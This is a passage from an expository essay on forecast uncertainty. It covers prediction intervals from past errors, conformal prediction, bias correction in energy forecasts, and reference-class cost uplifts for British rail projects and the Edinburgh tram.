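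The size of past errors also depends on the period chosen. Reifschneider and Tulip found much larger errors in growth and unemployment forecasts for 1996 to 2015, which includes the financial crisis, than for 1988 to 2007. Tulip had earlier found that the typical error in the Federal Reserve staff's growth forecasts was about 40% smaller after 1984 than before. A longer record is therefore not always better, because it may include errors from a time when the economy was less predictable.

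Reifschneider and Tulip point out that by using a 20-year window, they implicitly assume one crisis like that of 2007 to 2009 every 20 years. If such crises are rarer, the ranges are too wide. A single 20-year window gives almost no information about how often they happen.

The Federal Reserve deals with this by asking committee members whether they consider their forecasts more uncertain than those of the past 20 years, less uncertain or about the same. From October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority said each time that growth and unemployment were more uncertain than usual. These answers don't change the width of the published range, and it is unclear how much such judgements improve on it. Reifschneider and Tulip cite a study that questions the accuracy of similar judgements at the Bank of England about whether the risks were greater on one side of a forecast.

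The ranges have held up reasonably well. Since late 2007, 72% of the committee's forecast errors for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation have been within one root mean squared error. But the forecasts overlap and are affected by the same few events, so this is a weaker test than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

### Expected deaths and the pandemic

An interval can have good coverage over a whole year and still be too narrow or too wide in some seasons, as forecasts of weekly deaths show. To estimate how many people an epidemic kills, demographers forecast how many would have died without it and compare that with the actual number of deaths. In *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, Duerst and Schöley (2024) built intervals for such forecasts in 23 European countries.

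They cut each country's record into eight overlapping stretches of seven years, fitted a model to the first five years of each stretch, and forecast the remaining two. Five stretches supplied the errors for the intervals, two more served as a test, and the last covered the pandemic. They built one version of the intervals by fitting a lopsided bell curve to the errors and letting its width vary over the calendar year, and another from the raw quantiles of the errors. The table compares the coverage of both versions with that of the model's own formula on test data from 2016 to 2018. The target was 95%.

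| Interval | Whole year | Winter | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors, fitted curve | 91% | 89% | 94% |
| Past errors, raw quantiles | 86% | 86% | 91% |
| Model's own formula | 93% | 85% | 99% |

The formula's coverage came closest to 95% over the whole year, but only because intervals that were too wide in autumn offset ones that were too narrow in winter, when the severity of flu is hard to predict. The fitted curve did best on a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. The raw quantiles did worst, perhaps because they followed chance variation in a short record too closely. Letting the width depend on the season clearly helped, but Duerst and Schöley found no need to let it grow with the horizon, since the errors barely increased over 100 weeks.

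These intervals estimate how many people would have died in 2020 and 2021 without the pandemic. Nobody can observe that number, so the intervals' coverage for those years can't be measured. When actual deaths rose above an interval, demographers could take this as a sign of the pandemic's effect. Someone who had used the same intervals in 2019 to predict actual deaths would presumably have been badly wrong in the worst weeks, because the past errors behind them came from years without a comparable epidemic.

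The intervals from past errors were a more cautious baseline than the formula's. By the formula, deaths in most countries had to be 8% to 12% above the forecast to fall outside the 95% interval. With the past-error intervals, they could need to be 16% above it, and more in small populations. Even without a pandemic, deaths in a French winter week had up to a 20% chance of being at least 10% above the forecast.

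Duerst and Schöley defend the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones by quoting an earlier group of demographers, who argued that anyone who expects different errors should explain why. This seems a fair starting point. But in early 2020 there was an obvious reason to expect larger errors, and forecasters could not tell from past errors how much larger they would be.

### Many errors from one surprise

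If the commuter's ten errors had all come from the same two weeks of roadworks, her family would effectively have only one piece of evidence about how late she tends to be.

A formula makes this more precise. If n errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent errors, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent errors that would determine the average equally well:

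effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 errors and a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between each pair, the effective number of independent errors is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Collecting more errors of the same kind barely helps, because this number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

Correlations between forecasters can be much higher than 0.2. Reifschneider and Tulip found that their sources tended to make the same mistakes at the same time, with correlations typically between 0.85 and 0.98. Even at 0.85, six forecasters provide only about as much information as 1.1 independent ones, so agreement between forecasters is poor evidence of accuracy. In the Federal Reserve's latest figures, committee members' forecasts differ from each other by much less than past forecasts differed from the outcomes.

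A shared cause affects bias and scatter differently. Each error can be modeled as the sum of a surprise common to all the forecasts, which accounts for a share ρ of the variance, and a part specific to that forecast. Averaging many errors cancels the specific parts but not the common surprise. With 100 errors and ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is still about 0.46σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single error. An average error of almost half σ would therefore be unremarkable even if the forecasters had no lasting bias.

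The scatter around that average looks too small, because the average has absorbed the common surprise. When ρ is 0.2, the scatter is about 0.89σ, which is a minor problem. When ρ is 0.9, it is about 0.32σ, and the record looks like a strong bias with little scatter. An analyst who accepted that reading would shift the next forecast by the size of an old surprise and give it an interval about a third as wide as it should be. If the next common surprise is independent of the last one, the right correction is to make the interval much wider and leave the forecast where it is.

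Errors from overlapping forecasts of the same series are also correlated, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's study, notes for forecasts of a single technology. Both studies handle this by generating simulated cost records of the same lengths as the real ones, repeating the whole forecasting exercise on each, and checking whether the real errors look like the simulated ones. This shows how much the results could vary by chance, but only if the simulated process has the right kind of dependence.

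### Conformal prediction when conditions change

Conformal prediction, the modern version of ranking past errors, guarantees coverage for samples of any size, but only if the errors are exchangeable. A change in the mix of cases breaks that assumption, even if each type of case stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that standard intervals contain too few outcomes if hard cases become more common and too many if they become rarer. In the earlier example of a market that is turbulent half the time, the 80% interval had the right overall coverage. If the market becomes turbulent 90% of the time, overall coverage drops to about 65%.

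One remedy is to give some of the old errors more weight. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The analyst can favor errors from old cases that resemble the new one if the mix of cases has changed but outcomes still depend on circumstances in the same way, or favor recent errors if conditions are drifting gradually.

Both have drawbacks. The first requires a good estimate of how much more common each kind of case has become. The second effectively shortens the record. If each error counts 5% less than the one after it, even an endless record of independent errors is equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted ones, which is roughly the minimum for a 95% interval.

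The adaptive method from the electricity test, which widens an interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit, makes no assumption about how conditions change. It comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They proved that over T forecasts the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(a, 1 − a) + γ) / (γT)

where a is the miss rate the method starts with and γ is the speed of adjustment. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes whatever.

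The proof follows the method's working miss rate, which falls after every miss and rises after every hit. The change in that rate since the start equals γ times the accumulated gap between target and actual misses. The rate stays close to the range from zero to one, because below zero the interval is infinitely wide and cannot miss, which pushes the rate back up, and above one the interval is empty and always misses, which pushes it back down. The accumulated gap is therefore limited too, so the average gap, which is the accumulated gap divided by the number of forecasts T, shrinks as T grows.

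The bound is loose for short records. For a 90% interval with γ = 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used, it is about 181/T. It guarantees nothing for the first 181 forecasts, and guaranteeing coverage within 5 percentage points of the target takes 3,620 forecasts, or more than 14 years of daily stock market forecasts. With γ = 0.1, 200 forecasts are enough, but then two misses in a row at the start make the interval infinite. These are worst cases, and coverage can settle much sooner if the starting value is about right.

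Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, again with a target of 90%. They set the intervals from the latest 1,250 trading days and measured coverage over stretches of 500 days. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, intervals that didn't adapt failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals' coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. They chose four of twelve shares to present in detail because the non-adaptive method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

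Even so, an adaptive interval widens only after outcomes have started to fall outside it. This delay may be acceptable with daily data, but with ten-year forecasts the forecaster learns of the first miss only after ten years, and by then has issued ten years' worth of intervals that may share the same fault.

If a forecaster issues an 80% interval for each of the next ten years, the chance that all ten contain the outcome can be well below 80%. It would be only about 11% if the errors were independent, but it is higher in practice because errors at neighbouring horizons are usually positively correlated. The crude solution is to use a 98% interval for each year, which guarantees at least 80% for the whole path and requires 99 past errors at every horizon. *TRACE-CRC* (2026), a paper on forecasting the state of radio channels, describes newer methods that avoid some of this extra width by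 estimating how errors at different horizons are related, but these methods need many past forecasts of complete paths.

### An event that happens only once

These guarantees offer little for an event that will not repeat. The ordinary guarantee is an average over all the sets of errors and outcomes that could have arisen. The adaptive guarantee is weaker still. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that when conditions can change in any way, this guarantee covers only the average over a stream of forecasts. A method could meet a 90% target by issuing infinitely wide intervals nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time, though nobody could rely on any single interval.

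A forecast of when something will first happen has only one outcome, and once that outcome is known, nobody needs the interval any more, so there is no opportunity to adapt it. Even for economic forecasts, which do repeat, Reifschneider and Tulip see their ranges mainly as a way to show the public that the future is uncertain, and they consider it problematic to use them for explicit probabilities of specific events.

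An analyst can still use errors from forecasts of other events. The stated coverage then depends on a judgement that the new event is comparable with the old ones, and the errors alone cannot confirm that judgement.

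## Keeping or removing the average past error

An analyst who applies the errors of other forecasts to a new one has to decide whether to keep or remove their average, the bias. Adding the raw error quantiles to the new forecast keeps it, so the bias shifts the interval and the scatter of the errors sets its width. *Centring* subtracts the bias from every past error first, which removes the shift but keeps the width.

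Let m be the median past error and, as before, Q(p) the value below which a share p of the errors lies. For coverage c, the interval from raw errors runs

from ŷ + Q((1 − c)/2) to ŷ + Q((1 + c)/2)

and the interval from centred errors runs

from ŷ + Q((1 − c)/2) − m to ŷ + Q((1 + c)/2) − m

The widths are equal, because m comes off both limits.

Suppose nine past errors, as percentages of the forecast, were −30, −22, −18, −15, −12, −10, −6, −1 and 6. The forecasts were usually too high, and the median and average error are both −12. Subtracting this average from each error gives centred errors of −18, −10, −6, −3, 0, 2, 6, 11 and 18. With nine errors, an 80% interval runs from the lowest to the highest. The first two rows below show the results for a forecast of 200.

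| What happens to the bias | Limits, % of forecast | 80% interval | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | −30 to +6 | 140 to 212 | 176 |
| Removed by centring | −18 to +18 | 164 to 236 | 200 |
| Counted as extra scatter | −20 to +20 | 160 to 240 | 200 |

The last row uses a normal curve and the root mean squared error, as the Federal Reserve does. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, here 144 + 106 = 250, so more than half of the apparent scatter is bias. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) notes that a firm that overestimates its sales already holds too much stock, and that it adds more for the same mistake if it sizes its safety buffer from the same errors.

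### When the old bias lasts, and when it doesn't

The case for keeping the average past error comes from Lee and Scholtes. Their intervals reach the right coverage even when the forecasting model is wrong, but only if that average is kept. If conditions are stationary, the recorded average gets closer to the true bias as the record grows, so adding it to the forecast corrects the interval for that bias.

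Their simulation of biased forecasts used a constant bias of one standard deviation of the noise. Based on the normal curve, removing the average past error would have cut the coverage of the 80% intervals one step ahead from about 79% to about 60%, and a longer record of past errors would not have prevented this.

But an agency that discovers it has overestimated demand for ten years will probably change its model, and an outsider who then subtracts the old bias corrects the same mistake a second time. Conditions also change, so a bias caused by an unexpected boom may not return in the next decade.

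Subtracting an old error helps only if it resembles the next one closely enough. Suppose errors average zero in the long run and have variance σ², and the next error has correlation ρ with the latest known one. Subtracting the latest known error in full changes the variance of the next error from σ² to 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is smaller only if ρ is above 0.5. In simulations of ten years of monthly forecasts, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) likewise found that correcting a combination of two forecasts helps only when their errors are persistent enough. It recommends the correction when even one of the forecasts has a correlation as strong as 0.77 between successive errors.

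Long horizons make this much harder, because the latest known error of a ten-year forecast comes from a forecast made ten years ago. If the errors of forecasts made one year apart had a correlation of 0.77, and each additional year multiplied it by 0.77 again, the correlation would be only 0.07 after ten years.

Corrections can also fail even when the errors look predictable. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) found evidence that the bank's errors were partly predictable. Yet a standard correction, which fits a line relating past outcomes to past forecasts and applies it to the new forecast, consistently failed to improve accuracy.

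### Eighteen forecasts of American energy

*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) compares raw and centred errors on long-range forecasts from the US Energy Information Administration. The agency's *Annual Energy Outlook* gives a main projection and several alternative scenarios, with no probabilities. The main projection assumes that laws and regulations will not change, so it is not strictly a best guess, but Kaack and colleagues treated it as one.

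They chose 18 quantities, including the prices of oil, gas, coal and electricity, the production of fuels, and energy use in homes, businesses and transport. They used data from 1985 to 2002 to build the distributions and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014. They left out 2009 because the agency had revised that year's main projection but not its scenarios. Their ranking covered forecasts two to nine years ahead. For each quantity, there were 11 test forecasts at two years and five at nine years.

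Kaack and colleagues subtract the outcome from the forecast, so their signs are the reverse of those here. They also divide by the outcome, so centring large errors can imply impossible values. Suppose the median forecast of a price was 50% above the outcome, and another forecast was 60% below it. Centring in percentages subtracts 50 points from −60%, giving −110%, which implies a negative price. Kaack and colleagues therefore centred price errors in logarithms. The same error then implies a price of 3.75 times the forecast, which is large but possible.

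They compared four distributions:

| Method | Middle | Source of the width | Best for, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error quantiles | forecast shifted by the median error | past errors | 2 |
| Centred error quantiles | forecast | past errors | 4 |
| Normal curve from errors | forecast | standard deviation of past errors | 9 |
| Normal curve from history | forecast | past changes in the quantity itself over the same number of years | 3 |

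The last column ranks the methods by the *continuous ranked probability score*, which compares a whole forecast distribution with a single outcome. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x, and let S(x) be 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The score is the total squared gap between the two, and lower is better:

score = ∫ (F(x) − S(x))² dx

The score also equals the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast distribution, minus half the average distance between two such draws. For a point forecast, all draws are the same, so the score is the absolute error.

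Suppose the outcome is 10 units above the middle of the forecast. Lower scores are better, and a point forecast scores 10. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 scores 8.9, one with a standard deviation of 10 scores 6.0, and one with a standard deviation of 40 scores 10.3. A forecaster therefore can't get a good score just by making the distribution very wide, although that would work if forecasts were judged only by coverage.

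Raw quantiles did best only for coal production and residential energy use. Adding the median past error also made the point forecast more accurate only for those two quantities. For the other 16, the agency's uncorrected projection was better, so past bias seldom predicted later bias.

Correcting for the average past error can make forecasts worse. The outlooks of the 1990s greatly underestimated electricity sales, so the correction raised later forecasts, but sales hardly grew in the test period. The errors in coal price forecasts also changed direction. The agency forecast prices too high for a long period and then too low.

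Keeping the bias helped a good deal where it did last. Raw quantiles beat the second-best method by 12.7% for coal production and 7.2% for residential energy use, while for most other quantities the best method led by under 5%. But Kaack and colleagues identified the two exceptions from the test results, and it isn't clear how a forecaster in 2002 could have identified them in advance.

The agency's scenarios did much worse than the error-based distributions. On average, only 13.7% of outcomes fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. The agency does not present this as a probability range, and each scenario changes only one or a few assumptions, but readers who use it as a guide to uncertainty will badly underestimate that uncertainty. To score the scenarios, Kaack and colleagues treated the main projection and the highest and lowest scenario values as three equally likely outcomes.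 The normal curve from past errors scored significantly better for all 18 quantities.

Centred quantiles were significantly better than the same benchmark for 17 quantities, and raw quantiles for only six. I put more weight on this comparison than on the ranking because the two methods use the same errors and differ only in whether they remove the average past error.

 

The case against raw quantiles rests on a single test period, which included the 2008 recession and the start of the shale boom. Keeping the old biases might have worked better in a calmer decade. The significance tests also treat the scores of the 11 outlooks as independent, although the outlooks overlap. The ranking of the centred methods is even less certain. For natural gas prices and consumption, the two normal curves scored within about 1% of each other, and adding the 2015 outcomes reversed their order.

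The resulting intervals are much wider for some quantities than for others. With errors from all the outlooks up to 2016, the normal-curve method gives an 80% interval of 0.29 to 3.4 times the forecast for the oil price ten years ahead. For electricity sales, the interval runs from about 9% below the forecast to 11% above.

### Forecasts of the next two years

The same agency publishes a monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, which looks up to 24 months ahead. In the master's thesis *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, Agovic (2026) applied the same four methods to 17 quantities from 245 issues and got nearly the opposite result. Over all horizons, raw quantiles had the best or joint best score for 16 of the 17 quantities. Over the first six months, they were best for 12. For solar capacity, which the agency persistently overestimated, the raw quantiles' score was about half that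 of the centred quantiles.

Some of this difference may be real. A forecaster who looks a few months ahead soon learns of each error and can correct a bias while it still exists. But Agovic describes no separate test period. If Agovic used the same errors to build and test the distributions, no other single distribution could have a better average score on those errors than the raw quantiles. Raw quantiles did lose in a few cases, so the scoring probably didn't work exactly this way. Still, without held-out data, the result is weak evidence that old biases predict new ones.

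In Agovic's own figures, forecasts of US oil production 12 months ahead were on average 8.7% too high up to July 2008 and 3.1% too low afterwards. Correcting the later forecasts for the whole earlier bias would have made them about 11% too low. Over the full 20 years the two biases largely cancel, so an analyst who looked only at the overall average would have missed both.

A small bias can also grow. Forecasts of the natural gas price were 2.5% too high in the earlier period and 16.5% too high in the later one.

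### Carrying over part of the bias

An analyst who is unsure whether a bias will last can carry over part of it. Let τ be the usual size of lasting biases in forecasts of this kind, and s the standard error of the measured bias, meaning how far it is likely to be from the lasting one by chance. If lasting biases are as likely to be positive as negative, carrying over a share w of the measured bias leaves an expected squared mistake of

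(1 − w)²τ² + w²s²

The first term is the cost of correcting too little, and the second is the cost of adding noise. Their sum is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

For forecasts of when events will happen, each error can be measured as the logarithm of the actual time divided by the forecast time. If the average error is −0.4, carrying over all of it multiplies a new forecast time by e^(−0.4), or 0.67, so an event forecast for 20 years from now moves to about 13 years from now. If s and τ are both 0.4, then w is 0.5 and only half the average is carried over. The shift is then −0.2 and the multiplier is 0.82, which moves the same event to about 16 years from now.

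The answer depends heavily on τ, as the table shows for the same measured bias and standard error.

| Usual size of lasting biases, τ | Weight w | Multiplier | 20 years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 16.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 14.5 |

The best guide to the weight w is a set of similar forecasts with a record long enough to split in two. If groups of forecasts with an average error of −0.4 in the first half had an average error of −0.1 in the second, w should be about 0.25. The energy outlooks suggest a low weight at long horizons, as would any field where the errors have changed direction, which has happened with AI forecasts.

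An estimate of s should also account for correlation between errors that share a cause. Twenty independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.8 give an s of 0.18. If each pair instead has a correlation of 0.21, the twenty errors provide only about as much information as four independent ones, and s is 0.4. With τ at 0.4, an analyst who overlooked the correlation would carry forward 83% of the bias instead of 50%.

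Some methods use a threshold instead of a weight. The method in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) keeps a running estimate of the bias and corrects for it only once the estimate is large compared with the usual spread of the errors. After a lasting shift in the data, this improved the intervals by up to 32%, on a score that combines width and misses, for models that did not adapt by themselves. It made no difference for methods such as exponential smoothing, which absorb a shift within a step or two.

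The analyst should widen the interval to account for the remaining uncertainty about the bias, whatever share of the bias is carried over. At the best value of w, this uncertainty has a variance of τ²s²/(τ² + s²), or 0.08 in the example. Adding it to the scatter's variance of 0.64 raises the standard deviation only from 0.80 to 0.85. The 80% interval for the 20-year forecast then runs from about 5.5 to 49 years. Keeping the whole bias would give about 4 to 42 years, and removing all of it would give about 6 to 63, so the choice moves the upper limit by many more years than the lower one.

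## Reference-class uplifts for large projects

Past biases in American energy forecasts were a poor guide to later biases. Large construction projects have a more one-sided record, because most cost more than planned. Planners who use that record therefore add the average past error to the next estimate.

The method is called *reference class forecasting*, and it grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

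The members' guesses came from thinking about their own project, which Kahneman calls the *inside view*. The expert's second answer came from the results of other teams, the *outside view*. Reference class forecasting makes a procedure of the outside view. For a construction budget it has four steps:

1. Choose a *reference class* of finished projects that are comparable with the new one.
2. Calculate each project's overrun, which is the final cost minus the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate and after removing inflation. Plot the share of projects that stayed at or below each level of overrun.
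3. Choose an acceptable chance of exceeding the budget, such as 20%.
4. Find the overrun that only this share of past projects exceeded. Add that percentage, the *uplift*, to the new estimate.

As a formula, with Q(p) as before,

budget = estimate × (1 + Q(p))

where 1 − p is the acceptable chance of exceeding the budget. An uplift is therefore one quantile of past errors. It works like the upper limit of an interval built from raw errors, and there is no lower limit because the planner is worried only about overspending. Centring the errors first would remove the usual overrun, which is the very thing the planner wants to include.

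### British uplifts for rail

In 2003 the British Treasury told departments to correct their project estimates for optimism, using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, to work out the figures. His *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) gave separate uplifts for roads, for rail, and for bridges and tunnels. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects recalculated them from a much larger database in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The table shows the results for rail, including trams and metros, using estimates from the time of the decision to build.

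| | 2004 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the class (British) | 46 (3) | 355 (18) |
| Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | 40% | 19% |
| Uplift for an 80% chance | 57% | 60% |
| Gap between the two uplifts | 17 points | 41 points |
| Budget for a £300 million estimate, 50% chance | £420 million | £357 million |
| Budget for a £300 million estimate, 80% chance | £471 million | £480 million |

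Flyvbjerg's 2004 worked example gives £504 million as the budget with an 80% chance of being enough. That amount matches his 68% uplift for a 90% chance, so he seems to have used the wrong uplift.

The 80% uplift barely changed between the two studies, although the median overrun, which is the bias, fell by half and the distance from the median to the 80% level more than doubled. Most of the uplift corrected for bias in 2004, whereas most of it allowed for scatter in 2020. The larger 2020 database probably just contains a different mix of projects. It includes projects from as far back as 1964, so the lower median doesn't show that rail planners became less biased.

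Neither class is a random sample. In 2004 Flyvbjerg had cost data for 353 transport projects, rejected 85 because the data were poor, and used the 252 remaining projects in Europe and North America. He suspected that managers of projects with bad overruns were less willing to release their figures, so he thought the uplifts were probably too low. He didn't correct them because any correction would have been a guess. The classes also contain only finished projects, which in Kahneman's story would mean leaving out the 40% of teams that gave up.

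Flyvbjerg found no significant difference between British and foreign rail projects, but the test included only three British projects and was very unlikely to detect one. The 18 British projects in the 2020 data had a median overrun of 12% and an 80th-percentile overrun of 68%. Oxford Global Projects considers a sample of fewer than 20 projects too small, and recommends using the international figures for British railways.

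Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% uplift for funders with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. The department's official reviewers, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, disagree. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021), they point out that such a funder needs to add the average overrun, which is higher than the median because a few projects have very large overruns. In the 2020 rail data, the average is 30% and the median 19%. If all projects were the same size, a funder who added 19% to every budget would run short by about 11% of the original estimates.

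### Early estimates, late estimates and delays

British transport projects pass through three approvals, called the strategic outline, outline and full business case. Oxford Global Projects gives these rail cost overruns for estimates made at each stage:

| Business case | Average | Median | 80% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline | 56% | 19% | 121% |
| Outline | 33% | 19% | 77% |
| Full | 30% | 19% | 60% |

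The median stays the same and only the upper part of the distribution shrinks. Oxford Global Projects had not expected this. Its explanation is that planners stick to their first estimate on a typical project, while a minority of projects have large changes of scope that planners gradually discover.

The median may be constant because the early figures were made by adding a common adjustment to the full-business-case figures. For rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings, the 80% level is exactly 17 points higher at the outline stage than at the full business case, and exactly 61 points higher at the strategic outline stage. Four separate records are unlikely to produce the same differences. If the figures were adjusted this way, the constant median is weak evidence about how estimates mature. De Reyck and colleagues also doubted it. In their own earlier data on British rail projects,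 which followed the rail industry's finer planning stages, the median overrun was 40% at the first stage and 60% at the second. They would therefore have expected the medians for the strategic outline and outline cases to differ too.

For projects already under way, Flyvbjerg suggested in 2004 that planners reduce the uplift in proportion to spending, so that half the uplift remains once half the budget is spent. He chose this rule because nobody had the data for a better one.

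The Department for Transport's official uplifts shrink much faster. In January 2021, according to De Reyck and colleagues, they were 66%, 18% and 4% for rail at the three stages. The later figures are usually added to an estimate that already includes the average result of a risk simulation, whereas the 2020 figures apply to an estimate with no allowance for risk. For a 4% uplift to match the average overrun of 30%, the simulation would have to add 25%. The department also publishes the full 2020 curves, and its *TAG* (2021) workbook, updated in November 2023, lets promoters use them for extra analysis of uncertainty.

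The 2004 guidance had no uplifts for delays because there wasn't enough data. The 2020 update includes them, with 133 projects in the rail class. The median rail project took 20% longer than planned to get from approval of the full business case to opening, and 80% of projects overran by no more than 61%. A railway planned to open ten years after approval therefore has an even chance of opening within 12 years and an 80% chance of opening within about 16. For roads, the median overrun is 11% and the 80th percentile is 57%.

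### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed plans for Line 2 of a new Edinburgh tram for a Scottish Parliament committee. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. Arup applied the 2004 rail uplifts to the base estimate and got £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. According to Flyvbjerg, Arup thought even these figures might be low, because the plans were at an earlier stage than the projects in the reference class had been.

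The plans then changed, and in its final business case of December 2007 the promoter proposed a first phase from the airport to Newhaven for £498 million. That included a 15% risk allowance on construction, which the promoter considered enough for a 90% chance of staying within budget. The 2004 uplift for the same chance was 68%, but the promoter added no uplift.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, describe how the tram's planners reduced the uplift and then dropped it. In 2005 the planners classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a class whose data came from three road projects. They cut the uplift from 44% to 24% because they believed they were managing the risks well. By 2007 they expected their contracts to pass most risks to the builders, and they replaced the uplift with the 90% level of their own risk simulation.

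The planners defended this by saying that their allowance was larger than the official minimum, which was the average simulated risk plus 6%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the minimum for the first two phases together was £72.6 million, and the planners had allowed £51.6 million. Even £72.6 million was only about 14% of the base cost, so following the rule would not have helped much.

The tram's cost overran by 52% in real terms. If Flyvbjerg and Budzier measured this from the £498 million estimate, the final cost was about £757 million at that estimate's price level. The line that opened in 2014 also stopped in the city centre instead of continuing to Newhaven as planned.

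How unusual this was depends on whether the uplifts apply to the 2007 estimate with or without its contingency of £49 million. The table shows what the 2004 uplifts would have given in each case.

| Chance of staying within budget | Uplift on £498 million | Uplift on £449 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £697 million | £629 million |
| 80% | £782 million | £705 million |
| 90% | £837 million | £754 million |

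In the middle column, the final cost falls between the 50% and 80% levels. In the last column, it is slightly above the 90% level. Flyvbjerg intended the 2004 uplifts to be added to a budget that included normal contingencies, which supports using the middle column, although Arup had left the contingency out. On that reading, an ordinary 80% uplift would have covered the tram's final cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier also conclude that the overrun was not extreme. The case is better evidence of what happens when planners argue an uplift away than of costs that exceed the highest uplift.

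### Overruns far beyond the uplift

Some projects go far beyond the 80% budget. Flyvbjerg and Budzier collected 63 light rail projects and used a standard definition of a high outlier, a value above the top quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the top and bottom quartiles. If overruns followed a normal curve, about 0.35% of projects would be high outliers. In this class 6% were, with overruns of 143% or more. A £300 million tram with such an overrun would cost at least £729 million, compared with an 80% budget of £471 million from the 2004 figures.

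Flyvbjerg describes such distributions as *fat-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a normal curve would allow. In one common kind of fat tail, the chance of an overrun greater than x is proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 2, doubling the overrun divides the chance by only four. With 6% of projects above 143%, about 1.5% would be above 286%. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the average is also infinite when α is 1 or less. An analyst can still calculate an average from any finite record, but that average will keep jumping as worse cases are added.

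One reason to prefer quantiles for budgets is that the most extreme overruns don't change them. The 80% uplift is the same whether the worst project in the class overran by 150% or by 1,400%, as the Sydney Opera House did. For the same reason, the uplift doesn't show how much a project will cost if it exceeds its budget. A government that can afford a 60% overrun but not a 300% one also needs to know how likely very large overruns are.

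There is little evidence on the exact shape of the tail, since 6% of 63 projects is four projects. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) also treats an average above the median as a sign of a fat upper tail. That only shows that the distribution is lopsided, and many lopsided distributions have thin tails. Still, very large overruns are clearly more common than a normal curve implies, so it is odd that Oxford Global Projects left out the highest and lowest 5% of projects when calculating its averages. De Reyck and colleagues objected that extreme results are an important part of the risk.

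### Disputes over the baseline and the class

In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published a paper attacking Flyvbjerg's figures as myths. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in the same journal.

Researchers disagree about the *baseline*, the estimate from which an overrun is measured. Flyvbjerg uses the budget at the time of the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget when contracts are signed, and argue that the earlier baseline may inflate overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the contract budget is right for judging contractors, but that they want to know whether the people who approved a project had reliable figures, which a later budget can't show.

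An uplift can use either baseline, as long as the new estimate comes from the same stage as the estimates used to measure past overruns. If planners estimate a project at £100 million when they approve it and £120 million at contract, and it ends up costing £150 million, it has overrun the first estimate by 50% and the second by 25%. Adding 25% to the first estimate gives £125 million, which is £25 million too low. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found this mistake in the department's guidance, which applied overruns measured from the final decision to estimates made at the outline stage.

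The other disagreement is about which projects to count. In Flyvbjerg's original sample of 258 transport projects, 86% overran, and the average overrun was 28%. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui point to five studies of American state highways and to a study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, in which only 34% of 542 projects overran. Flyvbjerg and colleagues respond that the highway projects cost only one or a few million dollars on average, compared with $349 million in their own sample, and that two of the studies deliberately selected projects with overruns. The Grattan researchers also removed 56 projects because their overruns were too large. This is a serious problem, because an uplift calculated without the worst tenth of projects would be far too low.

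Flyvbjerg and colleagues are less convincing when they defend their sample. They agree that it is not representative, and argue that it understates overruns because managers hide bad results. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because much of the data is confidential. Even the department's reviewers could not replicate the 2020 calculations.

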